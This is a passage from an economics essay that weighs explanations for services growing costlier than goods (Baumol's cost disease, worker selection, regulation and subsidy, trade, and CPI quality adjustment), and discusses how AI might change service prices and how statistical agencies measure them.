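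An elasticity of exactly 1 fits the economy-wide data almost as well as 1.029. Duernecker and colleagues prefer the higher figure because household surveys from 1999 to 2015, with 87,017 observations, also showed the two kinds of service to be substitutes. Their main conclusion, that stagnant services are unlikely to take over the economy soon, holds at either value. In their simulation based on growth since 1999, yearly productivity growth falls from 0.81% in 2019–2039 to 0.74% in 2069–2089. This slowdown is much milder than the one Baumol derived for an economy that keeps the two kinds of output in proportion, where growth per worker eventually approaches zero.

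Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag on growth to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where some services with stagnant productivity have expanded a great deal.

Relative prices still diverge when customers switch away from services that have become more expensive. In Baumol's model, the price of a haircut depends on the barber's wage and how fast the barber works, regardless of how many customers cut their own hair instead. Switching only limits the share of a household's budget that goes to these services.

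### Are the workers different?

Alwyn Young (2014) challenges the claim that productivity really grows faster in goods than in services. He argues in *Structural transformation, the mismeasurement of productivity growth, and the cost disease* that the statistics don't separate changes in technology from changes in who works where.

As goods industries shrink and services grow, measured productivity will rise faster in goods even if technology improves at the same rate in both, because workers who switch sectors change the average in each. For example, ten factory workers might make between one and ten units an hour, 5.5 on average. If the five slowest leave for service jobs, the average for those who stay rises to 8 units, although no machine has improved. The workers who leave had earlier chosen factory work, probably because they were less suited to service work than the people already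 doing it, so average output per hour in services falls.

The argument holds only if people who choose a job because they are relatively good at it also tend to be better at it than people who choose something else. Marginal Revolution's *Is the cost disease of services an illusion?* (2014) illustrates this condition with typists, who must type better than lawyers do. If the people leaving factories were instead good at everything, their arrival would raise productivity in services.

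To measure the effect, Young needed changes in employment that were unrelated to productivity, so he used defence spending, which moves workers between industries for military and political reasons. When a sector's share of employment grew, the average effectiveness of its workers fell substantially, though the estimate was imprecise. The working-paper version, Young (2013), gives conventional estimates that productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services in the United States, and 1.4 points faster across the rich countries of the OECD. After correcting for selection, Young thought the true difference could be anywhere from 0.5 points in favour of goods to 0.4 points in favour of services.

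The rise in the relative price of services would still be real, but it would happen because employers had to pay more and more to attract people with less aptitude for service work. The gap would stop growing once workers stopped moving into services, whereas Baumol's gap keeps growing for as long as technology improves faster in goods.

Duernecker and colleagues answer part of the objection by counting labour in efficiency units, which corrects for differences between broad kinds of worker. Goods were still 0.8 points ahead after this correction. But the method cannot correct for differences within a group, such as those between two nurses with the same training but unequal talent for nursing.

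Shu replies more directly in *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, which compares the pay of people who had left manufacturing with that of workers already in their new sector. Young's argument implies that the newcomers would earn less. They did in education, health and public services, but in professional services they earned more. Shu concluded that selection contributes little to the cost disease overall.

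An earlier draft, Shu (2021), estimated this effect for 1989 to 2019. Selection explained about 17% of measured productivity growth in manufacturing and in business services, and removing it still left sizeable gaps between sectors. In public services, where productivity fell, selection explained about 52% of the decline. Young's mechanism therefore seems too weak to replace Baumol's across the economy, but it may well explain part of the poor productivity record of schools and hospitals.

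## Do regulation, subsidy and trade explain the gap better?

The Baumol effect explains about half of the gap between goods and services inflation, but not why hospital prices and college tuition have risen faster than wages. Marc Andreessen thinks the main cause is political. His March 2023 post, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, uses a chart much like Perry's to divide the economy in two. Makers of televisions and other lightly regulated products are free to use new technology, so their prices fall while quality improves. In health care, education, housing and anything the government provides or controls, Andreessen argues, prices rise because regulation, occupational licensing, cartels and price fixing keep new technology out. He expects that a wall-sized television will eventually cost $100 and a four-year degree $1 million.

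Mollman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen's 2017 version of this contrast described the expensive sectors as having almost no measured productivity growth, which is close to Baumol's account. His 2023 post attributes the slow growth to regulation, which he says makes technology in effect illegal in those sectors. He argues that as regulated services get more expensive and everything else gets cheaper, regulated services take up more and more of the economy, in the limit 99% of it. He concludes that AI is "already illegal" across most of the economy and so cannot cause mass unemployment.

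Taken literally, this is wrong, because no law bans AI from most of the economy, and physicians at Providence already use it for paperwork. The 99% figure is also doubtful, since Duernecker and colleagues found that buyers switch away from stagnant services about as fast as their prices rise. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that rules may stop AI from replacing the people whose work makes these services expensive. On Conversations with Tyler, in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, Andreessen names doctor licensing and teacher unions as forces that could in effect outlaw AI health care and education. By June 2026, in Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)*, he was describing how AI could transform both industries, and he called many of the biggest barriers institutional.

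### How a subsidy raises a price

In *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, Andreessen attributes the rising prices to the government subsidising products whose supply it also restricts. Prices rise more when sellers are less free to expand.

Suppose a town's doctors offer 100 appointments a day at $100 each. Each $1 drop in what patients pay brings in one more patient a day. The government then starts paying $30 towards each visit.

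| How supply responds | Price | Patient pays | Appointments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors add as many appointments as patients want at $100 | $100 | $70 | 130 |
| Each extra dollar in price brings one more appointment | $115 | $85 | 115 |
| Licensing fixes the number at 100 | $130 | $100 | 100 |

With a fixed number of appointments, patients gain nothing and the doctors receive the whole subsidy. For a small subsidy the general rule is:

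price rise = subsidy × demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Each elasticity here is the percentage change in the quantity bought or offered when the price changes by 1%. Television factories can expand easily, so a television subsidy would mostly benefit buyers. Training a doctor takes about a decade, and many rules govern who may train and practise.

The table shows a one-time price increase, but hospital prices have climbed for decades. For subsidies or restrictions to cause such a long rise, the subsidy must keep growing, the restriction keep tightening, or demand keep growing against the same restriction. Andreessen expects restrictions to last because of what economists call regulatory capture, in which the firms and professions that profit from restrictions lobby to keep competitors out, and regulators end up serving the industry they oversee.

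### What made schools and medical care expensive?

In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2019) make the most thorough case against this explanation. They conclude that the Baumol effect is the best explanation, though one might expect them to blame regulation because their publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, is a market-oriented research centre.

They first dispute the theory that waste made education expensive. Administration accounted for between 15.7% and 17% of spending at public colleges in every year from 1980 to 2014, with no upward trend. The share for buildings and equipment, which would include amenities such as climbing walls, fell from 9% to about 7%. In schools, instructional staff's share of spending stayed near 53% for 65 years. Costs also rose at similar rates in colleges, which compete for students, and in public schools, which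 mostly don't.

Spending on teachers did rise. American schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, after adjusting for inflation, or 5.5 times as much. Spending per teacher, about 90% of it pay and benefits, grew by a factor of 2.6. That is about 1.5% a year, which fits Baumol's explanation that schools must keep up with pay elsewhere. The remaining factor of about two came mostly from hiring more teachers per pupil, which Baumol's mechanism does not require. School boards and legislatures chose to hire the extra teachers with taxpayers' money.

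Health care looks similar at first. Since 1960 the number of physicians per person has more than doubled and their real income has tripled, so real spending on physicians per person is about six times as high. Malpractice payments, often blamed for rising costs, are about 0.12% of health spending.

But pay tripling is more than Baumol's model predicts. Average real incomes rose by about 50% over the same period, so physicians' pay grew roughly 1.2 percentage points a year faster than average. Nurses' pay also tripled. Between 2000 and 2025, hospital prices rose about 1.3 points a year faster than the simple Baumol formula implies. The periods differ and hospitals have other costs, but fast-growing medical pay could plausibly explain much of that excess.

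Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fast growth in medical pay to a rising price for skilled labour everywhere, noting that dentists, pharmacists, veterinarians and lawyers roughly doubled their incomes. All of these professions require a licence, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of restricted entry. Barbers need a licence too, but their real incomes have hardly risen since 1960, so a licence alone evidently doesn't make an occupation well paid. However, a barber's training keeps out far fewer people than a doctor's.

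The United States also has fewer physicians per person than most European countries, and pays them more. Helland and Tabarrok see this as a sign that Americans give up fewer real resources for their care than the spending figures suggest. Restricting the supply of doctors would also produce this combination of fewer doctors and higher pay.

They also argue that if regulation or inefficiency had simply raised costs, people would have bought less, yet Americans have bought more teaching and medical care as prices rose. This argument is weaker than it looks because it counts against explanations based on costs alone, but not against subsidies, which can raise price and quantity together, as in the middle row of the table. The increase in quantity does show that supply was never fixed.

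### Productivity, regulation and concentration across industries

Two industries are not much of a sample. Helland and Tabarrok therefore assembled a panel of 139 industries for 1987 to 2016 and compared the growth of each industry's real price with three possible causes:

- multifactor productivity, meaning growth in output that extra labour, capital, energy, materials and bought-in services cannot account for
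- federal regulation, from a Mercatus database called RegData, which counts words such as "shall" and "must" in the Code of Federal Regulations
- concentration, the share of sales that goes to an industry's four largest firms

Prices rose least where productivity grew fastest. Computers were at that end of the range, while in pharmaceuticals productivity fell and prices rose. Prices rose most in industries that combined the slowest productivity growth with the most college-educated workforces. Regulation showed little relationship with prices. Industry concentration showed a weak one, which disappeared when petroleum and tobacco were excluded.

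The productivity result is strong, though it shares the measurement problem of Nordhaus's earlier tests. The two null results deserve less weight because RegData covers only federal rules, and the rules that matter most to Andreessen's argument are state and local. States license doctors, certify teachers and set staffing ratios for child care, and cities decide where people may build.

The concentration measure can also understate hospitals' market power, because patients rarely travel across the country for treatment. A town's only hospital can charge monopoly prices even if the four largest chains have a small share of national sales. But hospital prices have risen by roughly 90% relative to the CPI since 2000, and to explain that on their own, mergers would have had to nearly double the price of care at the average hospital. Helland and Tabarrok add that growth in real health spending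 per person slowed from 6.2% a year in the 1960s to under 2% recently, which is hard to reconcile with ever-growing monopoly power.

Other research with the same database finds that regulation raises prices. *How do federal regulations affect consumer prices?* (Chambers, Collins and Krause, 2019) matched RegData to 61 categories of household spending from 2000 to 2012. When regulation of a category grew by 10%, its price rose by an extra 0.36% in the following year. The paper's headline estimate is larger, just under 1%, but it comes from the overall baskets of five income groups, which contain much the same goods and whose prices move together.

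Even if the category estimate is correct, it implies that growth in regulation raised prices only slightly. Direct federal restrictions on drugs and medical supplies rose by almost 90% over the period. If total regulation of the category had grown as much, the estimate would imply a price increase of about 2%, less than hospital prices rise in an average year. Restrictions on telephone service and on audio and visual equipment also grew, by about a third, while mobile plans and televisions were getting cheaper.

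*Reducing Regulations Produces Strong Economic Growth Responses*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, estimates that freezing regulation for ten years would lower the price level by about 5.7%. This would change the gap between goods and services only if the avoided rules would have burdened one more than the other. Tabarrok has argued that regulation may burden goods more, since much of its growth since the 1970s was environmental and fell on manufacturers.

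Regulation might also raise prices by slowing productivity growth, in which case Andreessen and Baumol would be describing different steps in the same process. In a Mercatus Center working paper, Davies found that output per hour grew 1.8 times as fast in the least regulated third of industries as in the most regulated third between 1997 and 2010. Fullenbaum and Richards (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Growth on Operating Costs*, found that costs per unit of output rise when a rule passes and again four to five years later, around the time firms have to comply. Neither result settles what caused the long-run pattern. Some industries may have had both light regulation and unusually good technological opportunities. If regulation were the main reason for slow productivity growth, the most regulated industries in Helland and Tabarrok's panel should also have had the largest price increases,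 but they didn't.

### Can an unchanging rule keep raising a price?

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts nearly all of Helland and Tabarrok's facts but rejects their conclusion. In *Why the Prices Are So Damn High: A Deeper Look*, he argues that they look for growth in regulation when a constant amount could push prices up. For example, a 1960 law capping rents at $500 a month would have no effect while market rents were below the cap. Decades later, the same law would cause a severe shortage because market rents had risen far above it.

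Likewise, in the town with 100 appointments, if patients become willing to pay 3% more each year, the price rises by 3% a year even though the rule never changes. A regression of price growth on regulatory growth would show no relationship.

This is a good objection, and it greatly weakens the RegData test, but almost any history of prices can fit it. When Tabarrok pointed out that health care prices did not start rising much faster after the government introduced Medicare, its insurance programme for older people, Caplan answered that without Medicare their growth would have slowed. Perhaps it would have, but the argument can't be tested unless some observation could count against it.

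In *Why the Prices Are So Damn High: Reply to Alex*, Caplan proposes testing whether prices have risen most in industries where government pays a large or fast-growing share of the bill. Helland and Tabarrok did not run this test. Caplan is confident that prices would show this pattern if the industries are weighted by size, but then education and health care would dominate the result, and both are already well known to be expensive and heavily subsidised. A more informative test would leave them out, or compare services within them that differ in who pays.

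Tuition growth has slowed recently, apparently because of weaker demand, which offers some support for Caplan's side. Caplan estimates that the Baumol effect caused less than half of the price rise in health care and education. He gives no calculation, but his estimate is in the same range as the comparison for hospitals.

His position is harder to defend outside those two sectors. Tabarrok notes that car repair became more expensive while cars became cheaper, and that shoe repair, tailoring and dry cleaning also rose in price relative to shoes and clothes. Governments hardly subsidise any of these services. Andreessen's own venture capital firm has published a Baumol explanation of the chart, *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury* (Danco, 2025), which argues that a technician who can earn $150 an hour installing cooling systems in data centres will not repair a home air conditioner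 for less.

### Does the pattern need a regulatory cause?

Vincent (2026) argues in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* that regulation, subsidy and trade do not explain the gap better than uneven productivity growth. He built a simulation with no subsidies, rules or market power, only a common wage and a different rate of productivity growth for each sector: 18% a year for televisions, 10% for toys, 4% for clothing, 0.2% for college and zero for hospitals. The simulated costs spread out in the same fan shape as the prices in Perry's chart. On this view, uneven productivity growth produces the basic pattern, and policy can only add to it.

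The simulation shows that a fan shape can arise without regulation. It cannot show how much regulation contributed to the real one, because Vincent chose the productivity growth rates for illustration rather than estimating them. Any set of rates that differed enough would have produced a fan. Some of his rates are also debatable, such as the 0.4% for child care, which is far below the official figure for the wider social assistance industry. And if strict rules keep a hospital's productivity growth at zero, the model's assumed rate already includes an effect of regulation.

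Vincent's better argument is that health care and education have also become relatively expensive in Canada, Germany and Britain, which organise and pay for them very differently. He cites Hartwig's study of 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2002, which found that Baumol's mechanism helped drive health spending. These findings are strong evidence against blaming any uniquely American policy for the basic trend, but weaker evidence against Andreessen's general claim, since all of these countries license doctors and subsidise medical care.

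American policy could still explain the high level of American costs. Helland and Tabarrok's comparison shows that the United States already spent more on health in the 1980s and 1990s than its income would predict, and that the excess has grown. They also say the Baumol effect does not explain why subway lines in New York and Los Angeles cost 2 to 10 times as much to build as in other rich countries. They attribute the difference largely to union contracts and to a legal system with many opportunities to block a project. Housing may be another exception, because restrictions on building raise rents wherever more people want to live, however productive the builders are.

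### How much did imports contribute?

Most of the products that got cheaper can be shipped in containers, and most of the services that got more expensive have to be produced near the customer. *Everybody wants a piece of Marc Andreessen*, a post on the Swedish blog Wood From Eden, raises this as a possible objection to Andreessen and answers that governments regulate local activities because they can. That may be true, but trade remains a separate reason for falling goods prices.

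Trade can lower a price without any improvement in technology. Suppose a toy sells for $20, of which $8 pays for labour. If the manufacturer moves production to a country where the same labour costs $2, and passes on the whole saving, the price falls to $14. If the industry takes 15 years to move, toy prices fall by a little over 2% a year over that period and then stop falling. A statistician who saw only the price index might mistake this for steady technical progress.

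The timing of the growth in Chinese imports matches only part of the price record. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports to the United States then grew very quickly. Durable goods prices rose 2.8 percentage points a year more slowly than services prices between 1984 and 2000, and 3.6 points more slowly between 2000 and 2019. Cheap imports are an obvious possible reason the gap widened, but faster progress in electronics would have the same effect. For goods as a whole, which include food and fuel, the gap hardly changed.

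The gap also opened long before Chinese imports surged. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, the real price of consumer goods roughly halved between 1950 and 2016, while that of services rose by 57%. Imports don't explain all the exceptions either. Mobile phone service became much cheaper although it isn't imported, and college textbooks became much more expensive although they are easy to ship. Trade probably made manufactured goods cheaper than American productivity alone would have, especially after 2000, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap and doesn't directly explain why tuition rose faster than wages.

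Trade and regulation overlap in immigration law. Although a patient in Ohio cannot import a hospital stay, more doctors could move to Ohio from abroad. Caplan therefore argues that immigration law restricts labour-intensive services most, and that medical prices could not have risen much if any qualified worker in the world were free to come. RegData's industry counts would not capture this restriction.

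### What each explanation implies for AI

If slow productivity growth in services causes the gap, AI lowers a service's relative price by raising its output per hour. In Vincent's simulation, the gap widens when only software improves faster, because wages rise everywhere and hospitals have to match them. Similarly, AI that only speeds up industries already improving quickly would make care and teaching relatively more expensive. The gap would narrow if AI raised productivity faster in services than in goods, which Helland and Tabarrok think may happen.

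Restricted supply leads to a different forecast. Suppose AI halves the cost of billing in the town with 100 appointments. There are still 100 appointments and patients are willing to pay the same, so the price stays at $130 and the doctors keep the saving. If AI could carry out the consultation itself but the law required a doctor, the price would also stay the same until the law changed. But if AI took over enough paperwork for each doctor to see 15% more patients, there would be 115 appointments and the price would fall to $115 without any change in the rules. AI can therefore partly offset a limit on the number of professionals by making each of them more productive, but rules that limit the service itself or forbid AI to provide it would have to change first.

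Governments may also write new restrictions. Danco expects many to require that a human perform or sign off on safety-related work. The person who does the last 1% of a job could then earn very high pay, because the job can't be finished without them. Caplan predicts that AI will barely change education and will change health care only modestly, since organisations that depend on government money have little reason to cut costs. His disagreement with Tabarrok is easy to test. If tutoring software and automated diagnosis become good and cheap while tuition and medical bills keep rising, Caplan will have been right that weak incentives to cut costs are the obstacle.

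If trade caused much of the fall in goods prices, that fall is a poor guide to what automation will do. Moving a factory abroad replaces expensive labour with cheap labour, which leaves less in wages for AI to save. The toy that now sells for $14 contains only $2 of factory labour, so replacing all of that labour with free robots would lower the price only to $12.

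## How much of the gap comes from the way prices are measured?

Comparing a toy's price this year with its price last year is easy if the toy has not changed. But many products change quickly, so statisticians have to decide how much of a price difference reflects a change in quality. They routinely make this correction, called quality adjustment, for televisions, but they have no equally settled way to make it for heart operations. Part of the gap in charts like Perry's could therefore come from measuring goods and services differently.

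### How a $500 television gets cheaper

Suppose the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracks a television that costs $500. The shop stops selling it, and the nearest replacement also costs $500 but has a larger, sharper screen. The BLS estimates that $250 of the new set's price pays for the better features. It subtracts that amount and records a price of $250, a 50% fall, although a buyer still pays $500.

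If this happens five times, the index drops to about 3% of its starting level (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). This 97% fall is close to the one in the official television index since the late 1990s, even though the shop price in this example never changed. No shop sells a television for $16, the price the index seems to imply. Sherwood News' *TVs don't actually cost 98% less* makes the same point by describing a typical set from 2000, an ugly block with thick glass and perhaps a VHS player on top.

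The Bureau values features with a hedonic model, a regression that uses the prices and features of many televisions to estimate an implicit price for each feature (BLS, *Using a Hedonic Model to Adjust Television Prices*). If a replacement set is worse than the old one, the Bureau adds the difference in value instead of subtracting it. Brown and Smucker (2024), in *Alternative data sources for high-tech products in the CPI*, estimated a research version of such a model. They found that in January 2021 an OLED screen, which gives a clearer and brighter picture, roughly doubled the price of an otherwise similar set.

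The television index falls mainly because sets lose value quickly once newer ones arrive, not because of the hedonic model. Most of the time the Bureau compares a set's price with the earlier price of the same set. At the national retailer that Brown and Smucker studied, sets from the 2020 model year cost $622 on average in January 2021 and $393 in March 2023. The average price of all sets rose from $479 to $560 over the same period because shoppers kept moving to newer, more expensive models. Two indices that compared only identical sets fell by 19% and 27%, while the official index fell by 14.5%. An earlier Bureau study that Brown and Smucker cite also found that, over a longer period, the television index would have fallen about 1.4 percentage points a year faster without any replacements or hedonic adjustments.

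An index that tracks identical sets treats the whole price difference between old and new models as a difference in quality. This may overstate the improvement, because sellers may charge eager buyers a high price at first and then cut it for people willing to wait. If so, some of the decline has nothing to do with better televisions. Brown and Smucker consider this possibility, but they also find that their index falls faster when their statistical model includes more features, which suggests that at least some of the decline comes from improvements a simpler model misses. Their two research indices fell by 12.6% and 19.5% between January 2021 and June 2023, compared with 15.3% for the official index, so the choice of method matters a fair amount even for a well-studied product like televisions.

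The fall is real in the sense that $500 now buys a far better television, but it does not leave a household with more money to spend on other things. People who would have been happy with the old set gain little if nobody makes it any more.

### Does this explain why goods look cheap?

Televisions are too small a category to explain much of the gap. They made up 0.2% of the CPI basket in 1997 and about 0.14% in recent years. If their price had stayed flat instead of falling by around 13% a year, goods inflation would have been only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points a year higher.

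*Twenty-one years of adjustments for quality change* (Williams 2022) recalculated the whole CPI without the Bureau's explicit quality adjustments. The adjustments had lowered inflation by just 0.04 percentage points a year between December 1998 and December 2019. Some of that reduction came from services, including phone plans and cable television, which had some of the largest downward adjustments. The adjustments raised measured prices for most clothing and footwear. Even if the entire reduction had come from goods, which make up roughly 40% of the basket, goods inflation without the adjustments would have been only about 0.1 points higher.

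This figure leaves out the implicit adjustment made when the Bureau follows an identical product as it ages. There seems to be no estimate of how much that adjustment lowers goods inflation compared with services inflation. But Williams shows that the Bureau is far from treating every price increase on a new version as better quality. Including replacement products added 0.63 points a year to inflation, compared with an index that followed only identical items.

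### The price of treating a heart attack

In medicine, by contrast, measurement can overstate price increases. The CPI prices specific services, such as a hospital stay, but patients are paying to get better. If a more expensive operation saves more lives, an index of service prices may record the higher price but not the better outcome.

*Are Medical Prices Declining?* (Cutler, McClellan and Newhouse, 1998) compared two ways of pricing heart attack treatment between 1983 and 1994. One tracked the prices of medical services, while the other measured the cost of treating a heart attack after allowing for the value of better health.

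Suppose, for example, that the price of treatment rises from $20,000 to $26,000, and patients live a month longer on average. If a year of life is worth $120,000, the extra month is worth $10,000. Patients pay $6,000 more for a gain of $10,000, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by $4,000, or 20%. If a year of life is worth only $60,000, the month is worth $5,000, and the quality-adjusted price has risen by $1,000, or 5%. Whether the adjusted price rises or falls can therefore depend on the value assigned to a year of life, which has no market price.

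Cutler and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of heart attack treatment fell by about 1% a year relative to general inflation. Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1999), in *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments*, give a useful breakdown:

| Way of pricing heart attack treatment | Yearly change relative to general inflation |
|---|---|
| Traditional service price index | about +3% |
| Corrected service price index | perhaps +1% to +2% |
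| Cost of treatment, allowing for health gains | −1% to −2% |

The first correction updates the mix of treatments more often and uses the discounted prices that payers negotiate. It does not depend on any improvement in health. The second requires researchers to work out how much of the improvement in survival came from medical treatment and how much from other causes, such as changes in diet or smoking.

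Heart attacks may be a favourable case, because treatment improved so much. *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dunn, Hall and Dauda, 2022) extended the approach to many conditions, using more than 8,000 studies that compare what a treatment costs with the health it produces, along with estimates of how quickly new treatments spread. In official statistics, medical prices rose by 0.53% a year relative to general inflation from 2000 to 2017, or 9% in total. After quality adjustment, they fell by 1.33% a year relative to general inflation, or 20% in total.

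A hedonic model like the one for televisions would not work well here. Dunn and colleagues point out in a supplement that the method assumes buyers respond to prices, but patients rarely pay the full price of their care, so the researchers had to value the health gains directly. Their estimate also relies on published studies, which may favour treatments that turned out well.

These results complicate the explanation of hospital prices, because an index that overstates price rises also understates productivity growth. Duernecker and colleagues measured productivity growth of 0.11% a year for hospitals and nursing homes. Adding the 1.9-point difference that Dunn and colleagues found would raise this to about 2%, almost as fast as in goods. This correction is generous, because much of the improvement came from drugs and devices that other industries make, but hospital productivity may still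 have grown faster than measured.

Adjusting prices for quality doesn't lower the bill. A family with an expensive insurance plan pays for today's medicine and usually can't choose 1983 treatments at 1983 prices. Quality-adjusted prices measure whether medical care has become better value, but the unadjusted price is the better guide to whether people can afford it.

### Which tuition does the CPI follow?

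Net tuition is what students pay after grants. Higher Ed Dive, a news site, reports estimates for first-time, full-time students from the College Board, an organisation that tracks American college prices:

| Type of college | Net tuition and fees, 2025–26 | Peak year | Change since peak, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public four-year | $2,300 | 2012–13 | −48.3% |
| Private non-profit | $16,910 | 2006–07 | −14.6% |

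In 2025–26 dollars, the peaks were about $4,450 and $19,800. These are averages, and the amounts differ widely between students. A family that receives no grant still pays the published price.

The CPI tracks a mixture of published and net tuition, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has adjusted only some of the tuition prices in its sample for scholarships and grants since 2003. According to an older BLS factsheet, the sample excludes students with full scholarships because they pay no tuition. The index may therefore miss the saving when a student goes from paying part of the price to paying nothing.

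The CPI appears to have followed published tuition more closely than what students at private non-profit colleges paid. According to BLS's *College tuition and fees increase 63 percent since January 2006*, the tuition index rose 63% between January 2006 and July 2016, while consumer prices in general rose 21%, so tuition rose about 35% relative to other prices. Yet real net tuition at private non-profit colleges was never higher in that decade than at its start.

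Using net tuition adjusts for grants, which are a discount rather than a change in quality. A quality adjustment would measure whether a year of college teaches more than it used to, or improves graduates' lives by more. According to the same factsheet, when tuition rises without an identifiable cause, the Bureau counts the whole increase as a higher price. Education seems to have no equivalent of Dunn and colleagues' index, and the direction of the missing correction is unclear. Better equipment would make the official index too high, but if students learn less than they once did, it would be too low.

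### How much of the gap remains?

Between 2000 and 2019, service prices in the CPI rose about 1.6 percentage points a year faster than goods prices. A rough calculation shows how much the available corrections would narrow that gap.

Medical services make up about a tenth of all services in the CPI. Lowering their price growth by Dunn and colleagues' 1.9 points reduces services inflation by about 0.2 points a year. Tuition, other school fees and child care make up another 4%. The tuition index rose about 2.9 points a year faster than consumer prices between 2006 and 2016. Removing that excess from the whole group lowers services inflation by a further 0.1 points, though the evidence doesn't justify removing that much.

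| Measure of the gap, 2000 to 2019 | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Official CPI | 1.6 |
| Medical care priced by outcomes | 1.4 |
| Medical care priced by outcomes, and no excess growth in education prices | 1.3 |

About four-fifths of the gap remains. Removing explicit quality adjustments from goods prices instead, so that goods and services are treated equally, leaves a gap of at least 1.5 points. Both results are approximate because the calculations apply recent spending weights to earlier years and the medical correction covers a slightly different period.

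Services other than rent, medical care and education make up about a third of the services basket, and nobody seems to have measured their quality comprehensively. To close the remaining gap on their own, they would have needed unrecorded quality improvements of about 4% a year for two decades. That is hard to believe of haircuts, funerals or car insurance. Unrecorded improvements in goods would widen the gap again.

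The corrections matter more for individual prices. Hospital prices rose 2.7 points a year faster than the CPI, and subtracting the general medical correction would leave a gap of less than one point, though hospitals may have improved faster or slower than medical care as a whole.

Official inflation may be too low, contrary to the usual assumption that it is too high. Becker Friedman Institute's *Inferring Prices from Quantities* (2026) summarises research by David Argente, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Munseob Lee, who infer prices from how households divide their spending instead of adjusting products one at a time. They conclude that an inflation measure many American policymakers prefer is too low. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Inflation Being Understated?* (2026) puts the shortfall at up to 1%. An error in the overall rate need not change the gap between goods and services, but the finding is a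 reason not to assume that better measurement always lowers measured inflation.

### A better chatbot for the same $20

Measuring the price of AI subscriptions is more like measuring the price of phone plans than of televisions. Shops discount old televisions when new ones arrive, so the improvement shows up as a falling price. A phone company usually keeps a plan's price steady until it replaces the plan. In Brown and Smucker's data, 97.6% of phone plans had no price change from one month to the next, compared with 34.7% of televisions.

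AI companies often do the same. CBS News reports that the vast majority of households paying for generative AI spend $20 a month. If the company replaces the model behind that subscription with a better one, an index that follows the subscription records no change, so it overstates inflation. It would understate inflation if the company kept the price at $20 but allowed fewer messages.

The unrecorded improvement could be very large. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tracks the price software developers pay for the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, roughly a word fragment, fell by about 97% a year. After adjusting for the longer answers that newer models write, the fall was 94%, so the same money bought about 16 times as much output a year later. Korinek and McKelvey warn that benchmark scores may not translate into economic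 value. For example, someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't get 16 times as much value from it every year.

So far, missing falls in AI prices has probably had only a tiny effect on the CPI. *Generative AI news US households budget for AI*, from crypto.news, reports that about 3% of Bank of America's customer households paid for AI in early 2026, with median spending of $20 a month. That averages about $7 a year across all households, perhaps 0.006% of the CPI basket. Missing a 94% price fall would therefore raise measured inflation by less than 0.01 percentage points. Subscription spending would have to grow almost twentyfold before the error reached 0.1 points.

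AI inside ordinary software could matter more, especially in the PCE index, which gives software a much larger weight than the CPI does. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, note that the CPI software index, which the PCE index was also using, has no explicit quality adjustment. It used to capture improvements indirectly, through discounts on old versions, but subscriptions with continuous updates leave no old version to discount. Companies may also raise subscription prices because customers use more AI, and the index would then count the extra use as inflation.

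Barbarino and colleagues tried adjusting inflation for software quality over the four months to March 2026. New versions of three leading AI models scored 39.4% better on average than their predecessors. If a quarter of that gain carried over to consumer software, yearly core PCE inflation (which excludes food and energy) would have been 3.96% instead of 4.22%. If half did, it would have been 3.73%. These figures are illustrations. Even the one-quarter case assumes that ordinary software became about 10% better in four months, although many people who pay for a spreadsheet never use its AI assistant.

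### Free advice and late arrivals

Suppose a tenant who would once have paid a lawyer $300 to check a lease now asks a free chatbot. If the advice is equally good, the tenant's cost has fallen from $300 to zero. The CPI misses this drop because the lawyer still charges other clients $300 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't treat a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer. Measured inflation is therefore too high when the tenant switches. Legal fees later get a smaller weight in the index as households spend less on lawyers, but that doesn't correct for the missed price cut.

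The size of the error depends on the quality of the advice. If the chatbot overlooks a clause that costs the tenant $1,000, the free service was not cheaper. A tenant who would not have paid a lawyer also gains something, but less than $300. The bias can also run in the other direction. If a company starts charging for a service that was free, and the index includes only the paid version, it misses the price increase.

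New services also tend to enter a price index after their price has fallen. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that the CPI for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it was slow to include mobile phones. Late entry usually makes measured inflation too high, but it would make it too low if a company had already raised its price from a low introductory rate.

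Including the service on its first day would solve only part of the problem. A hedonic model can value a larger screen because older televisions also had screens, but it has no earlier price for something people could not buy before. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, doubt that any practical technique can handle such cases. They argue that mobile phones did not lower the general price level in any clear sense when they arrived.

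American statistical agencies do not appear to have announced a method for AI services specifically. The nearest change is a new composite price index for software, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the PCE index, announced in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) gave September 30 as the date for the revised data. The new index's stated purpose is to match the mix of software that consumers buy, not to measure how much AI improves it. In Britain, the ONS, the national statistics office, highlighted houmous, pet grooming and dashboard cameras among its additions to the 2026 basket, but no AI service.

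Legal advice is one of the services that AI seems most likely to make cheaper, but its price has become harder to track. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has rarely published its CPI for legal services since 2023, and the latest figure is for September 2024. BEA (2026) found that the unpublished figures had begun to change erratically, and decided to replace them with producer prices for the legal services that households buy. Those prices may show whether lawyers lower their fees, but they still leave out people, such as tenants, who have stopped hiring lawyers.

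## Which prices would AI lower, and by how much?

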